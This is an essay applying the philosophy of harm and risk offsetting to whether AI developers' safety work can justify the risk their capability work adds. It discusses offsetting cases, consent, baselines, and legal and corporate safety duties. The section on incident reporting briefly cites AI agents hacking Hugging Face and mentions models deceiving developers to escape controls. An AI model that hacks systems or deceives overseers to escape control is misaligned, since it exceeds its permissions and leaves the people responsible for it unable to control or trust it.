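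Baras thinks it does not follow that Nikita is like Marvin. Someone who only removed carbon from the air would also move storms from some people to others, so the fact that offsetters do this is no reason to prefer staying at home. Elson adds that he changes where tornadoes strike even by going to the supermarket tonight instead of tomorrow. Marvin, by contrast, could have left the family alone. The weather argument shows that most carbon offsets do not prevent the harm of the flight, but it does not show that buying them is as bad as arson. Elson reports that Broome has since moved to a view closer to his own, on which an offset can be just if it leaves nobody at greater risk.

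### Why it may be better not to emit

Baras nevertheless holds that not emitting is always morally better than emitting and offsetting, other things being equal. One of his reasons is timing. If left unburned, fossil fuels would keep their carbon out of the air for 100 to 200 million years on average, whereas trees rot and release most of theirs within about a hundred years. Offsets also tend to take effect after the emissions, which speeds up warming in the meantime and leaves people less time to adapt. A traveller could in principle solve these problems by buying more offsets. Baras also takes up the philosopher Lara Buchak's worry that people should be especially cautious when they gamble with the interests of others, and he suggests the same remedy for it.

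Extra offsets do not answer Baras's objection about personal involvement. He imagines a crowd secretly polluting a reservoir of drinking water, with each person adding a little toxin. One person adds some toxin and then extracts the same amount, while another adds none. The water is equally dangerous either way, but Baras thinks it is significantly better to add none, because the person who adds and extracts takes part in a harmful scheme. A colleague objected that carbon, unlike a toxin, is not harmful in itself. Baras replied with a version in which people throw in carrots, which react with a chemical already in the water. Two in three carrots make the water more toxic and one in three makes it less toxic, and he thinks the same verdict applies.

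Baras also imagines being able to afford a private jet, knowing that if he does not buy it, someone else will and will emit slightly less than he would. He thinks buying it would be wrong because of his personal involvement, but that it would be a different matter if buying it reduced emissions significantly. The example is a poor test of his view because buying the jet also raises emissions. If the other buyer would emit slightly more, the case would closely resemble that of a developer who builds a dangerous model because a less careful rival would otherwise build a more dangerous one. On Baras's view, being slightly safer than the rival would probably not justify building the model, but being much safer might.

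### A different weight on the same scale

*Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) defends some offsets without claiming that they prevent the harm. In its example, the evil B has a machine that is about to give the innocent C a mildly painful zap. How much the zap hurts depends on the weight on a scale attached to the machine. The scale now holds seven pounds. A bystander, A, can take a weight off only if he puts one of his own on or pays a large fee.

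If A does nothing, he does no wrong, because the fee is high and he has no special duty to C. If he is tired of carrying a one-pound weight and leaves it on the scale, he makes C's pain worse, which is clearly wrong. But if he puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one off because he likes blue better, the scale still holds seven pounds, and C seems to have no more reason to complain than if A had walked past.

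Deigan argues that A has still harmed C. The red weight is on the scale when the zap comes and makes it worse, as every other weight there does, and removing the blue weight did not change that. A person can prevent himself from shooting anyone with his own gun by unloading it, but not by unloading someone else's. A also cannot use a lesser-evil justification, because the swap does no significant good and he could have paid the fee and removed the blue weight without adding the red one.

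If Deigan is right, a harmful act can be permissible even though it is unnecessary. This could help justify a developer's capability work even if the developer could do its safety work without it, provided that the developer does not already owe people that safety work.

But leaving C no worse off doesn't always make A's action permissible. In a case Deigan calls Zap Replacement, A stops B from zapping C and then zaps C himself at the same voltage. C feels what he would have felt if A had stayed away, yet A acts wrongly. Deigan therefore counts something as an offset only if a harmful event is coming whatever the agent does and its severity depends on some quantity at a certain time. Before that time, the agent must lower the quantity by at least as much as he raises it. In Zap Replacement, B's zap never comes, and A alone causes the harm.

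On this basis Deigan proposes replacing the usual constraint against doing harm with one against increasing a harm without offsetting it. He first considers requiring a matching decrease for each increase, but A could then add two one-pound weights, remove one, and count that removal against both additions. A simpler version applies to the total effect of A's actions: "Don't allow your net contribution to a harm be positive." Ordinary violence still breaks this rule, since someone who punches a stranger contributes all of the harm.

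Deigan then makes the rule stricter by requiring that the agent's net contribution not be positive for any *aspect* of the harm, such as its intensity or duration. If one scale set the voltage of the zap and another set its length, he thinks A could not move weights between them to make the pain longer but less intense without C's consent, even if the pain was no worse overall.

He does not settle whether people can offset carbon or meat in this way. Carbon seems to fit, because the harm plausibly depends on one quantity, its concentration in the air. But he sees difficulties about timing and which harms count as the same, and he is somewhat sceptical that preventing other people's emissions is enough. More surprisingly, meat might fit too, because the harm may depend on how much demand particular suppliers perceive at particular times. Jeff could lower that demand by paying someone else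 not to buy from the same supplier. Jeff would have to know that the other person was going to buy the meat, would not buy something just as bad instead, and had not planned the purchase in the hope of being paid. A donation to animal charities in general would probably not qualify.

### Where safety work belongs

None of these works discusses AI, so applying their categories to safety work takes some further reasoning. Safeguards on a developer's own models are the easiest to place. Like the smokestack filter or the repaired brakes, a filter that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon prevents harm that the model itself would have done. But John and colleagues assume that Hiroki is certain to catch the brick, and no developer can be certain that its safeguards will work. If a filter stops nine attacks in ten, the developer has to justify the remaining risk in some other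 way.

Nobody can compensate the victims of extinction afterwards. John and colleagues' definition allows for benefiting people before the harm reaches them, so a developer might point to the medicines or income that its models provide. But if Gemma had never agreed to the deal, she could receive money in advance and still have a complaint about her foot, and most people have made no agreement with an AI company. After a smaller disaster, the developer would owe the survivors compensation, but paying it would not make the disaster permissible.

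Research that makes other companies' models safer and advocacy for rules that bind those companies both look at first like on-target help to others. A developer could borrow an argument from Cripps (2016), *On Climate Matters*. She argues that if people may offset their emissions by paying others to emit less, there is no principled reason why they may not do so by funding research into green technology, promoting better policy, or possibly helping people adapt to a warmer climate. Her analogy is a man who wants to hold loud parties on Fridays. He could pay the students on his neighbour's other side to give up their even louder Saturday parties, or he could soundproof his walls. Safety research, political advocacy and preparation for disasters such as pandemics correspond closely to her three proposals.

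Cripps's claim is conditional, however, and she does not say that any of these offsets succeeds. She also discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's character Wayne, who keeps cheating on his wife and exposing her to disease, and tries to justify this by investing a few dollars in a company looking for an HIV cure. A developer that adds risk now in the hope of a research breakthrough later is uncomfortably similar. Cripps responds to such uncertainty by saying that people should buy more of an offset the more speculative it is. That works less well for extinction, because a discovery made after everyone is dead does no good, unlike a tree that absorbs carbon late.

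Offsetting is in one respect easier to defend for extinction risk than in the weather case, where the tornado hits Jessica and misses Sumaiya, because extinction would kill everyone alive. If a developer's research stops a rival's model from killing everyone, it protects the same people whom the developer's own model endangers. The objection that the developer harms some people in order to help others is then much weaker. It still applies to some extent, because a catastrophe in 2030 and one in 2060 would kill partly different people, and smaller disasters would harm only some people.

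Having the same victims is not enough for offsetting, though. In Zap Replacement, C is the victim of both zaps. If a developer saved humanity from a rival's model and its own model later destroyed humanity, the developer would be in the same position as A. The rescue would have given people some extra years but would not have offset their deaths.

### One catastrophe or several

On Deigan's account, research on other companies' models can be an offset only if all the developers are adding weights to the same scale. Even then, his conditions don't fit exactly. In his example, C is certain to be zapped and the weights determine how much it hurts, whereas extinction may never happen and capability work mainly affects how likely it is. Someone could extend the account to quantities that determine a probability, but Deigan does not.

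The shared quantity is also hard to identify. The best candidate may be the speed of the race between developers, since a faster race leaves everyone less time to prepare. A company that sped up the race with one release could slow it by delaying another or by winning support for a common limit. Published safety methods fit less well. They make other models less dangerous, but each of those models could cause a catastrophe by itself, so each is more like a separate zapping machine than another weight on the scale.

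Catastrophic risk also has more than one cause. An AI system could pursue goals its makers did not intend (misalignment), or people could use one to cause harm (misuse), for example by making a biological weapon. A company, a government or a small group could also use AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.

Deigan counts the two zaps in Zap Replacement as different harms, even though they have the same effect on C. By the same reasoning, an epidemic that a terrorist starts and one that a misaligned AI starts are different harms, even if they kill the same people and those people have little reason to care about the cause. Concentrated power also differs in its result, since most of its victims might survive but lose their freedom.

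Some safety work lowers one risk and raises another, so the verdict on a developer can depend on how one counts the harms. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably reduces misalignment, but it also gives a terrorist or a dictator a more dependable tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's work as a whole lowers the risk of catastrophe from misalignment by three percentage points and raises the risk of permanent dictatorship by one. Someone who adds up the risks would approve, but Deigan's constraint forbids the work, just as it forbids A to make the zap longer in exchange for making it less intense.

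The ban on counting a removal twice also applies to safety research. A developer might cite the same published research to defend several models in turn, but each new model adds risk, and the research reduces risk only once.

Deigan admits that his account has a gap. Many philosophers explain the constraint against doing harm by people's right to control their own minds and bodies, but he finds it unclear how this right could explain why it matters which of two identical zaps C receives. A developer could use this gap to argue that people who care only about their chances of surviving and staying free may not mind which company or kind of failure endangers them, as long as those chances do not get worse.

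## Whether it is enough that nobody's risk goes up

Some philosophers agree with people who care only about their chances of survival. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity judge a risky act by the prospect it leaves each person with, not by which accident ends up hurting whom. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2021), they argue that when someone raises a risk and also lowers it by the same amount, the two actions together can sometimes be permissible even if the first alone would not be.

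### The boat and the extractor

Barry and Cullity's simplest case is Boating and Extracting, which Berkey (2024) restates with figures in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* A man goes boating, and his boat releases 100 units of a toxin into the river. By itself, this would cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream, for example by giving each of 10,000 residents an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying from cancer. While he is out, he runs an extractor that removes 100 units of the toxin. Barry and Cullity judge that he does nothing wrong as far as risk is concerned, and Berkey finds this plausible.

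They reach this verdict by comparing the town's risk with a Standard Baseline, "the prospect of harm faced by that population without the performance of S", where S is everything the man does, boating and extracting together. If he had done neither, the townspeople would have had the same chance of cancer, so he imposes no risk on them. To be permissible, S must not impose an excessive risk on any individual or group compared with this baseline. Barry and Cullity add other baselines for people who already had a duty to reduce the risk and for people who stop someone else from imposing one.

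The words "any individual or group" make this stricter than a comparison of totals. Let *a*ᵢ be the risk that a developer's capability work adds for person *i*, and *s*ᵢ the risk that its safety work removes for that person. Comparing totals requires only that the sum of all the *s*ᵢ be at least as large as the sum of all the *a*ᵢ, while judging by prospects requires *s*ᵢ to be at least as large as *a*ᵢ for every person, unless there is a good enough reason for the difference.

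Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, use the probabilities supported by the evidence that the agent can reasonably be expected to have when he acts. A man who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if an all-knowing ballistics expert could have predicted that the bullet would miss, and his own confidence that it would miss does not excuse him. Elson defends the same choice of probabilities. If the weather is deterministic, the objective chance that a flight causes a given tornado is either 0 or 1, but the traveller cannot find out which, and it seems wrong to judge him by facts he could not have known.

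Barry and Cullity do not discuss AI, but their standard also applies to the start of a training run. Facts that nobody has discovered may already settle whether the new model will be dangerous. A harmless result does not show that the developer was careful, just as arriving safely does not show that the drunk driver was. Optimism among the developer's staff does not lower the risk. The developer also cannot lower the risk by declining to run tests, because people can reasonably expect a company in its position to know the results.

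### Shaking the bag

Suppose one of 100 people must suffer some harm, and a lottery decides who. Each person has a numbered ball in a bag, and just before the draw somebody shakes the bag. There is a 99 percent chance that the shaking changes who loses, but each person's chance of losing is still one in 100. Barry and Cullity conclude that shaking the bag imposes no risk, although it almost certainly makes someone suffer who would otherwise have escaped.

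Barry and Cullity find the same difference on the river. Meg takes out her motor boat and runs an extractor, while Peg goes rowing. Peg adds no toxin, but her oars stir up what is already there. Both women may change who falls ill without making anyone more likely to. In Two Rivers, Greg boats on Meg's river but runs his extractor in another one, with a different town downstream. The total amount of toxin stays the same, but people in the first town face more risk and people in the second face less. Barry and Cullity do not see how Greg could justify this to the first town by pointing to the lower risk in the second.

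Stefánsson thinks people who offset their emissions are like Greg. A flight may cause one storm and the offset may prevent another, as when the tornado hits Jessica and misses Alex. Stefánsson holds that the duty not to harm is a duty to each specific person, so the traveller cannot fulfil his duty to Jessica by sparing Alex.

Barry and Cullity reply that he has confused two claims. Some people will probably suffer who would not have suffered if the traveller had stayed at home. But if he buys enough offsets at the right times, he does not make any particular person more likely to suffer. The people in Greg's first town, by contrast, do become more likely to suffer. The weather is so chaotic that the evidence available when the traveller acts does not identify anyone whose risk he raises.

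Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing also changes who gets hurt, because it alters the timing of many drivers' journeys and eventually affects who has an accident. Stefánsson had discussed a similar example, going for a walk, and answered that we should be more confident that emitting and offsetting harms someone than that going for a walk does. Barry and Cullity point out that this cannot be the whole difference, because a person who shakes the bag can be 99 percent confident of harming someone. They allow that shaking it might still be objectionable, perhaps as a way of playing God, but insist that worsening someone's prospect is a further and more serious wrong.

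Stefánsson and Mac Willners then proposed a different lottery in *Why Offsetting is Not Like Shaking a Bag* (2023), which Elson quotes. Two bags each contain a ball for everyone in the world and some blank balls. A person whose ball is drawn from the harm bag is harmed, and a person whose ball is drawn from the benefit bag receives a benefit. Someone who draws from both bags leaves the total expected harm unchanged, but the person harmed and the person who benefits will almost never be the same. Stefánsson and Mac Willners see a strong moral reason not to draw. Elson sees no injustice in drawing, because everyone is in both bags and the benefit is escaping a harm. Barry and Cullity reply in *Another Shake of the Bag* (2023) that the critics have mistaken the point of the original example. They argue that showing that someone changes who is harmed does not show that he worsens anybody's prospect.

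Barry and Cullity have the stronger argument about risk. Stefánsson's storms show that the offsetter will probably have victims, which his opponents never denied. But even if nobody's risk goes up, the victims may still have grounds for complaint. In *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, Mintz-Woo (2024) argues that not knowing whom one will harm is a poor defence. He thinks it adds a further injustice, because nobody can then put things right with the victims.

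Mintz-Woo also describes a moderate position on which people may shift harm from some to others if this reduces the total, but not if the total stays the same. This position would allow many ways of cutting emissions, even though they also change where storms occur, but would not support emitting and then offsetting exactly. By the same reasoning, a developer that added two percentage points of catastrophic risk and removed three might be justified, but one that added two and removed two would not be.

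### Offsetting or doing more good

Stefánsson's other objection would apply even if offsetting imposed no risk. He takes the emissions as given and considers only how the traveller should spend the money. As his earlier comparison showed, the money would do more good if given to a malaria charity than if spent on an offset. The traveller may have some special reason to undo a risk he has imposed himself, but Stefánsson thinks this reason is weak when the expected harm to each person is tiny, and that the good the charity would do outweighs it.

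Barry and Cullity answer that if someone can do a thing with or without a serious risk to others, it is wrong to choose the risky way and spend the savings on good works. For example, it would be wrong for a driver to leave his brakes unrepaired and send the repair money to a malaria charity. Barry and Cullity acknowledge that this answer does not fully justify the traveller. He could also enjoy himself in some way that emits less and give away what he saves, so he still needs to explain why he flies and offsets instead.

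When the risk is extinction, offsetting it and doing more good mostly stop conflicting. A rise of two percentage points, as in the earlier hypothetical example, gives each living person an extra one in 50 chance of being killed, which is 160 million expected deaths among eight billion people. The expected harm to each person is no longer tiny, and few charities could do as much good as removing that harm would. But a developer still has the third option of doing the safety work and not building the model, and it needs some reason for not choosing that.

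### The mercenary's vest

According to John and colleagues, judging by prospects has a more basic flaw. They criticise the *ex ante* version of contractualism, the view that an act is permissible if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In this version, a person's objection depends on their prospect before anyone knows how things will turn out, whereas in the *ex post* version it depends on the outcome.

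In John and colleagues' example, Mercenary's Ex Ante Offset, a repressive government has sent Carolina to kill civilians. She sees a crowd sheltering beside a wall from her colleagues' gunfire and fires several rounds almost straight up, at an angle she has calculated will land them on the crowd about 30 seconds later. Then she realises how appalling this is and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, with no idea who will put it on. John and colleagues stipulate that the vest reduces each person's risk of death by as much as her shots increased it. Nobody's risk is higher than if she had done neither, yet she has clearly acted wrongly. They think this would be just as clear if there were ten billion people in the crowd and the bullets took paths as complicated as those of carbon emissions.

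One reply is that Carolina had not thought of the vest when she fired, so on the evidence at that moment she was making everybody more likely to die. This is a fair point about the story as told, and it also counts against a developer that builds a dangerous model now and only later looks for safety work to offset the risk. But Carolina would hardly be less of a murderer if she had planned to throw the vest all along.

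A better reply is that an act can avoid one kind of wrong and still be wrong in another way. Barry and Cullity claim only that unchanged prospects remove the complaint that someone was reckless or negligent, not that they make an act morally unproblematic. Carolina is trying to kill people, which is not recklessness, and many philosophers think it is wrong to aim at someone's death whatever the effect on the odds. John and colleagues argue that any principled account that condemns her will also condemn ordinary offsetting, since the causal structure is the same. But her intention is not part of the causal structure, and travellers do not intend to kill storm victims, nor do AI developers intend to cause extinction.

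This reply works less well when the gunman has no wish to kill. In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have fired. Someone curious about the gun turns on the switch and fires recklessly beside a crowd. He knows that he will kill some people and save an equal number. Neither is his purpose, but he still acts very wrongly.

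Hill's referees suggested two differences between the gunman and the boater. The first is that the gunman's switch takes no effort to use, so he arguably owed those people the rescue anyway. Hill replies that the boater's extractor is just as easy to turn on, so if the gunman owed the rescue, the boater did too. The second is that each shooting victim dies from one person's bullet, whereas one boater's toxin mixes with everyone else's. Hill replies that the shooting would be no better if the bullets blended together in mid-air and separated again before they landed.

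Hill concludes that the boater also acts wrongly, because the boater causes one expected death for a small pleasure available on another river. Hill thinks people may emit greenhouse gases in their daily lives because they would have to give up a great deal to stop, and one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. His justification does not rely on offsets. If he is right, a developer has to compare the risk it adds with what it would give up by not adding it, and its safety work elsewhere does not help justify that risk. A company would lose a great deal by giving up frontier AI, but not enough to justify 160 million expected deaths.

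Someone who judges by prospects could instead take account of who does the killing. *Increasing the risk that someone will die* (Byrne 2022) defends offsetting, including carbon offsetting, in cases where one act makes a death more likely but the person who does it is no more likely to kill anyone. Carolina seems to do the reverse, since each civilian is no more likely to die than before but is more likely to be killed by her. This would explain, still in terms of probabilities, why she acts wrongly. It would also count against a developer that builds a model capable of killing everyone and makes a rival's model safer, because people are more likely to be killed by this developer even if their total risk is no higher.

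### Prospects or outcomes

Judging by outcomes, however, gives counterintuitive verdicts on some risks that a society imposes on its members, as Suikkanen finds in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Almost any useful activity on a large scale will eventually kill someone, and that person's objection is very strong when judged afterwards. Judging by prospects avoids this problem but makes it hard to explain why the people who are eventually hurt should be compensated, as *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under.

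*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers another alternative, weighing people's complaints by objective risk instead of the risk the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence gives a new training method a 2 percent chance of producing a model that escapes control, but facts about the method already make that outcome almost certain. On the objective view, everyone has a very strong complaint against a company that uses the method. This is harsh on a company that could not have known, but it gives developers a reason to find out more before they act.

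Extinction would kill everyone alive, so a developer cannot shift that harm from one person to another the way shaking the bag does. If the developer lowers the total risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, each living person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe falls by one percentage point, so nobody is in the position of Greg's first town.

An offset of extinction risk therefore looks much like Meg's if we judge it by prospects. It may fail completely if what matters is the outcome, because the developer's own model could still kill the people the developer had made safer, as in Zap Replacement.

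### People on different rivers

Most disasters that AI could cause would not affect everyone. A model that helps criminals attack water systems mainly endangers people whose water companies have weak defences. If its developer also publishes research that makes biological attacks harder, it protects a different and larger group. The first group is then in the same position as Greg's first town, because the risk to them may rise even if the total risk falls.

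Elson's defence of offsets would not cover this case, because it depends on nobody knowing who will be harmed. He imagines teaching a class in a room where one of the air-conditioning units is about to explode, and he cannot warn the students. He may let them change seats if he doesn't know which unit it is, but if he knows it is the one above Willemena, he wrongs William by asking him to swap with her. A developer with evidence about which places its model makes more vulnerable is in the same position as the teacher who knows which unit will explode.

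Even when everyone faces the same risk, AI may benefit only some people. If safety work reduces each person's risk by at least as much as development adds (*s*ᵢ ≥ *a*ᵢ), people who get nothing from AI have no complaint about added risk, though they may object to how the gains are distributed. If the safety work falls slightly short, people who receive new medicines or higher wages may have reason to accept the remaining increase in risk, while people who gain nothing bear it only for the benefit of others.

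Where safety money should go may also depend on who is already well off. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, describes Jennifer, whose car has exposed residents of a wealthy neighbourhood to a slight extra risk of cancer. With $1,000 she could remove as much of the gas as she released there, remove gas from a poor neighbourhood where cancer is 25 times as common, or give the money to a malaria charity. Berkey thinks that she has wronged the wealthy residents and probably owes them an apology, but that she has stronger reason to help the others, since the wealthy are unjustly advantaged even after what she did. If he is right, a developer with a limited budget for making up for small risks should sometimes protect poorer people it has not endangered. But Berkey takes Jennifer's driving as given, so his argument does not show that anyone may impose the risk.

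Timing can also leave some people worse off. Elson admits that his defence fails if a flight raises everyone's risk before 2070 and the offset lowers it only afterwards, because people who live earlier are then worse off. Barry and Cullity think this difference is usually too small to matter for carbon. It could be larger for AI, where a company may release a model this year and hope that its research reduces risk in ten years. A 90-year-old woman would face the extra risk and probably die before the reduction, while her great-grandchild would live through both. The company may improve the child's prospects while worsening the woman's, even though extinction threatens them equally on any given day.

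This approach is harder to apply to people who are not yet born. If a catastrophe kills everyone before they are born, they never exist, and it is unclear whether someone who never exists had any prospects for the developer to worsen. If the world survives, a later generation inherits both the dangers and the discoveries of this one. A developer cannot count all the benefit to that generation while ignoring the risk to people alive now.

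### Whether consent still matters

People normally have to agree before someone else gambles with their lives, but it is less clear that they must when the gamble makes nobody's prospects worse. Elson argues that everyone could reasonably accept a draw from both bags, because it does not increase anyone's risk. Nobody knows who will be harmed, which he likens to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society. If Jessica knew that the tornado would hit her, she could not reasonably accept the draw without a very good reason. Deigan goes further and thinks that a bystander may swap one weight on the zapping machine for another even if the victim has explicitly refused.

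But leaving someone equally well off does not always remove the need for their consent. Deigan also says that a doctor needs a patient's permission to amputate the right leg to save the left, even if the patient values both legs equally. Mintz-Woo suggests that a cautious person could rationally refuse a new risk even when it comes with an equal chance of benefit. He concedes that this is hard to argue when the same outcome becomes more likely in one way and less likely in another. Extinction is such an outcome, so caution alone gives people little reason to refuse an offset that really leaves the chance of extinction unchanged.

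People have a better reason to object if they doubt that the developer's safety work offsets the risk it adds. In Boating and Extracting, everybody can agree that 100 units went in and 100 came out. With AI, one person may reasonably judge that a developer adds two points of risk and removes three, while another with the same evidence judges that it adds two and removes one. The first could accept the arrangement, but the second would be accepting a higher chance of death. Elson's argument for reasonable acceptance therefore does not apply to the second person, and the developer cannot make it apply by citing its own estimate, because it profits from a favourable one. People who judge that their risk goes up would need an actual say in the decision, or at least an assessment by someone they have reason to trust.

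## Safety work a developer already owes

Even if a developer's safety work leaves nobody at greater risk than if the developer had done nothing, people could still have a complaint, because the developer may have owed them that work anyway. Barry and Cullity illustrate this with a case called Business Opportunity, which Berkey restates with figures. People downstream who are worried about the toxin in their river pool their money and hire a man with an extractor to remove 100 units of it. He does, then goes boating and puts 100 units back.

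If the river held 1,000 units at the start, it holds 1,000 at the end, so by the Standard Baseline the man has imposed no risk. But the town had paid for the river to hold 900, and compared with that, his boat trip adds 100 units. Barry and Cullity therefore add a Moralized Baseline, which is the risk people would face if the agent did whatever he was independently obliged to do to reduce it and none of the other things being assessed. Berkey disputes another part of their theory but thinks this part is clearly right.

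For a developer, let *o* be the part of *s* that it independently owed. The Moralized Baseline is then *p* − *o*. The actual risk is *p* + *a* − *s*, so the risk that the developer has imposed is

(*p* + *a* − *s*) − (*p* − *o*) = *a* − (*s* − *o*).

Safety work that a developer already owed does not count toward the offset. The offset succeeds only if the developer's other safety work removes at least as much risk as its capability work adds.

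The town has paid the hired man to use the extractor, so he owes that work even if he would only do it on days when he takes the boat out. An actualist may think it permissible for a company to build AI if it would otherwise close its safety teams. Someone who accepts the Moralized Baseline will reply that if the company owes the safety work, its unwillingness to do that work without building AI is no excuse.

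One of Foerster's four possible restrictions is similar, that only acts beyond duty can offset anything. He allows that it could hold for wrongness but not for blame. The Moralized Baseline gives a reason to accept this restriction for risk, and it also covers acts that duty only partly requires. If the town pays for 100 units and the man removes 150, he can use the extra 50 to offset his boating.

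### What the law requires

A duty lowers the baseline only if it is independent of the risky act. Suppose a boater promises the town that he will run his extractor whenever he takes his boat out. The promise binds him only on days he goes boating, so if he boats and runs the extractor, he leaves the town no worse off than it had a right to be. Similarly, a developer's duty to do safety work lowers the baseline only if the developer would still owe that work if it built nothing more.

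Most legal duties fail this test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than extinction, including a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports.

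*Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which roughly means models whose advanced capabilities could do widespread damage to health, safety or society. Providers must test these models, assess and mitigate the risks they may pose across the EU, and report incidents to the authorities. Those risks include loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

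A company that had never built such a model would owe nothing under either law. These duties therefore resemble a driver's duty to keep his brakes in repair. The repair counts even if he does nothing else to make the roads safer. The developer may likewise subtract the effect of legally required safeguards from *a*, but it cannot also use them to offset the remaining risk.

How much is left depends partly on how demanding the law is. SB 53 lets companies decide what their frameworks should say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. *California State Politics AI Safety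 Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that California law sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release and does not require developers to submit to audits.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. It mostly applies only when someone has been hurt, when a catastrophic risk has done harm, or when a model has deceived its developer to escape controls. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, California said the incident fell below the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The European rules are stricter on paper, because they require providers to mitigate risks as well as describe them. Since August, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models,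 block market access*). But a developer can obey all these laws and still add a good deal of risk.

### What companies have promised

Many of the companies' own promises also concern only the models they build. In its Preparedness Framework, a policy for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promised to publish its models' scores in each category of risk. When it released GPT-4o in 2024, it gave only an overall rating and published the category scores later. Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company also concerns its own models, since the evaluators would have little to evaluate without new ones. Keeping such promises can reduce *a*, or at least help others estimate it.

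A promise to do research that protects people from everyone's AI is more like taking the town's money. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to doing the research needed to make advanced AI safe and to encouraging others in the field to adopt that research. Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is similar. Neither document specifies how much research is required, so a company could do very little or a great deal and say that it had kept its word. This makes it hard to derive a value of *o* from either document.

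In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the alignment of superintelligence over the next four years. Two of its leading researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, were to run a new team called Superalignment, though the company said it expected other teams to contribute as well. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, and the company had four years to use it. Many people thought the pledge was larger, and took it to mean that a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would go to safety.

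Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, which critics say never received the promised share of computing power. That summer, US senators asked whether the company would honour its commitment. OpenAI answered that it had made the commitment "to AI safety over a multi-year period", had always meant the pledge to cover safety efforts across the company, and was still keeping it.

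The change of wording from superintelligence alignment to AI safety makes a large difference to the calculation. Computing power that OpenAI spends on filters for ChatGPT reduces the risk from ChatGPT, whereas research on aligning superintelligence could reduce the risk from any company's future systems. OpenAI had promised the second kind of work, and nothing in the announcement made it depend on building further models. The pledge therefore seems to pass the test, and research that fulfils it cannot offset anything. If OpenAI counted its product safeguards towards the 20 percent, it would be claiming credit under the pledge for reducing risks that its own products create.

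Even this pledge was for computing power rather than results, so nobody can say how much it should have lowered the baseline. It was still more precise than the usual standard. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the EU's code should give the people responsible for managing risk "appropriate resources", including computing power. A regulator would find it harder to prove a breach of that rule than a failure to provide the pledged fifth.

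### Counting promised research

Suppose a developer's new model would add 10 units of risk, and safeguards on that model remove 6, leaving 4 to offset. The developer also publishes research that removes 4 units by making other companies' models safer, so the total risk is the same as if it had done nothing.

If the developer had never promised the research and had no other duty to do it, it has imposed no risk by either baseline. If it had promised all of the research, people were entitled to a risk 4 units lower than before, and the developer has imposed 4 units by using up that reduction. If it had promised research worth only 2 units, it has imposed 2. To get back to zero after promising all of the research, it must remove another 4 units of risk through work it does not already owe, such as paying for university research it had never agreed to support.

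Breaking the promise does not help the developer. Suppose it promised research that would cut risk by 4 units, but the research it delivered cut risk by only 1. Total risk is then 3 units higher than if the developer had done nothing, and 7 units higher than people were entitled to expect. Of those 7 units, 4 come from building the model and 3 from the promised research it did not deliver.

This way of counting seems to punish companies for making promises. If one developer promises research worth 4 units and another quietly does the same research without a promise, people end up equally safe, yet only the first developer counts as having imposed a risk. Part of the answer is that people usually get something in return for a promise. The man on the river got paid, and a company that pledges safety research may find it easier to recruit staff and to persuade legislators to leave it alone.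 But a company could still reasonably decide to promise as little as possible. It would have less reason to do so if developers owed some safety work whether or not they had promised it.

### Safety work that costs almost nothing

Hill believes that people have such duties. If someone can remove toxin from the river by flicking a switch, gives up nothing by doing so, and has no reason to leave it off, Hill thinks he must flick it whether or not he goes boating. On this view, the man in Boating and Extracting also fails the Moralized Baseline, even though nobody hired him. He should have run the extractor and not gone boating, and compared with that, his trip adds one expected death.

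This creates a dilemma for Barry and Cullity, because Hill's gunman, whose gun dissolves other people's bullets, also only has to flick a switch. Either easy rescues are a duty and both the boater and the gunman have imposed a risk, or they are not a duty and neither has.

Hill simplifies the problem to a case with three buttons. Button A gives you as much pleasure as a martini. Button B gives you the same pleasure but causes one expected cancer death in the next town. Button C prevents one expected cancer death there. You can press C with either A or B, but you can't press both A and B. Pressing B and C leaves the town's risk unchanged, but Hill thinks it is plainly wrong because the risk from B is serious, the pleasure is trivial and available from A, and you ought to have pressed C anyway.

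Two of the paper's referees tried to rescue the theory by distinguishing imposing a risk from other wrongs. One pointed out that Barry and Cullity clear the boater only of imposing a risk, so he might be acting wrongly for some other reason. Hill replies that they cannot clear him just because the total is unchanged, since it is also unchanged in Business Opportunity, where they say the man does impose a risk. The other referee suggested that the gunman's fault might be that he fails to lower the risk to the crowd, not that he raises it. Hill answers that an opponent could say the same about the man the town hired, and then Business Opportunity would no longer show the need for a Moralized Baseline.

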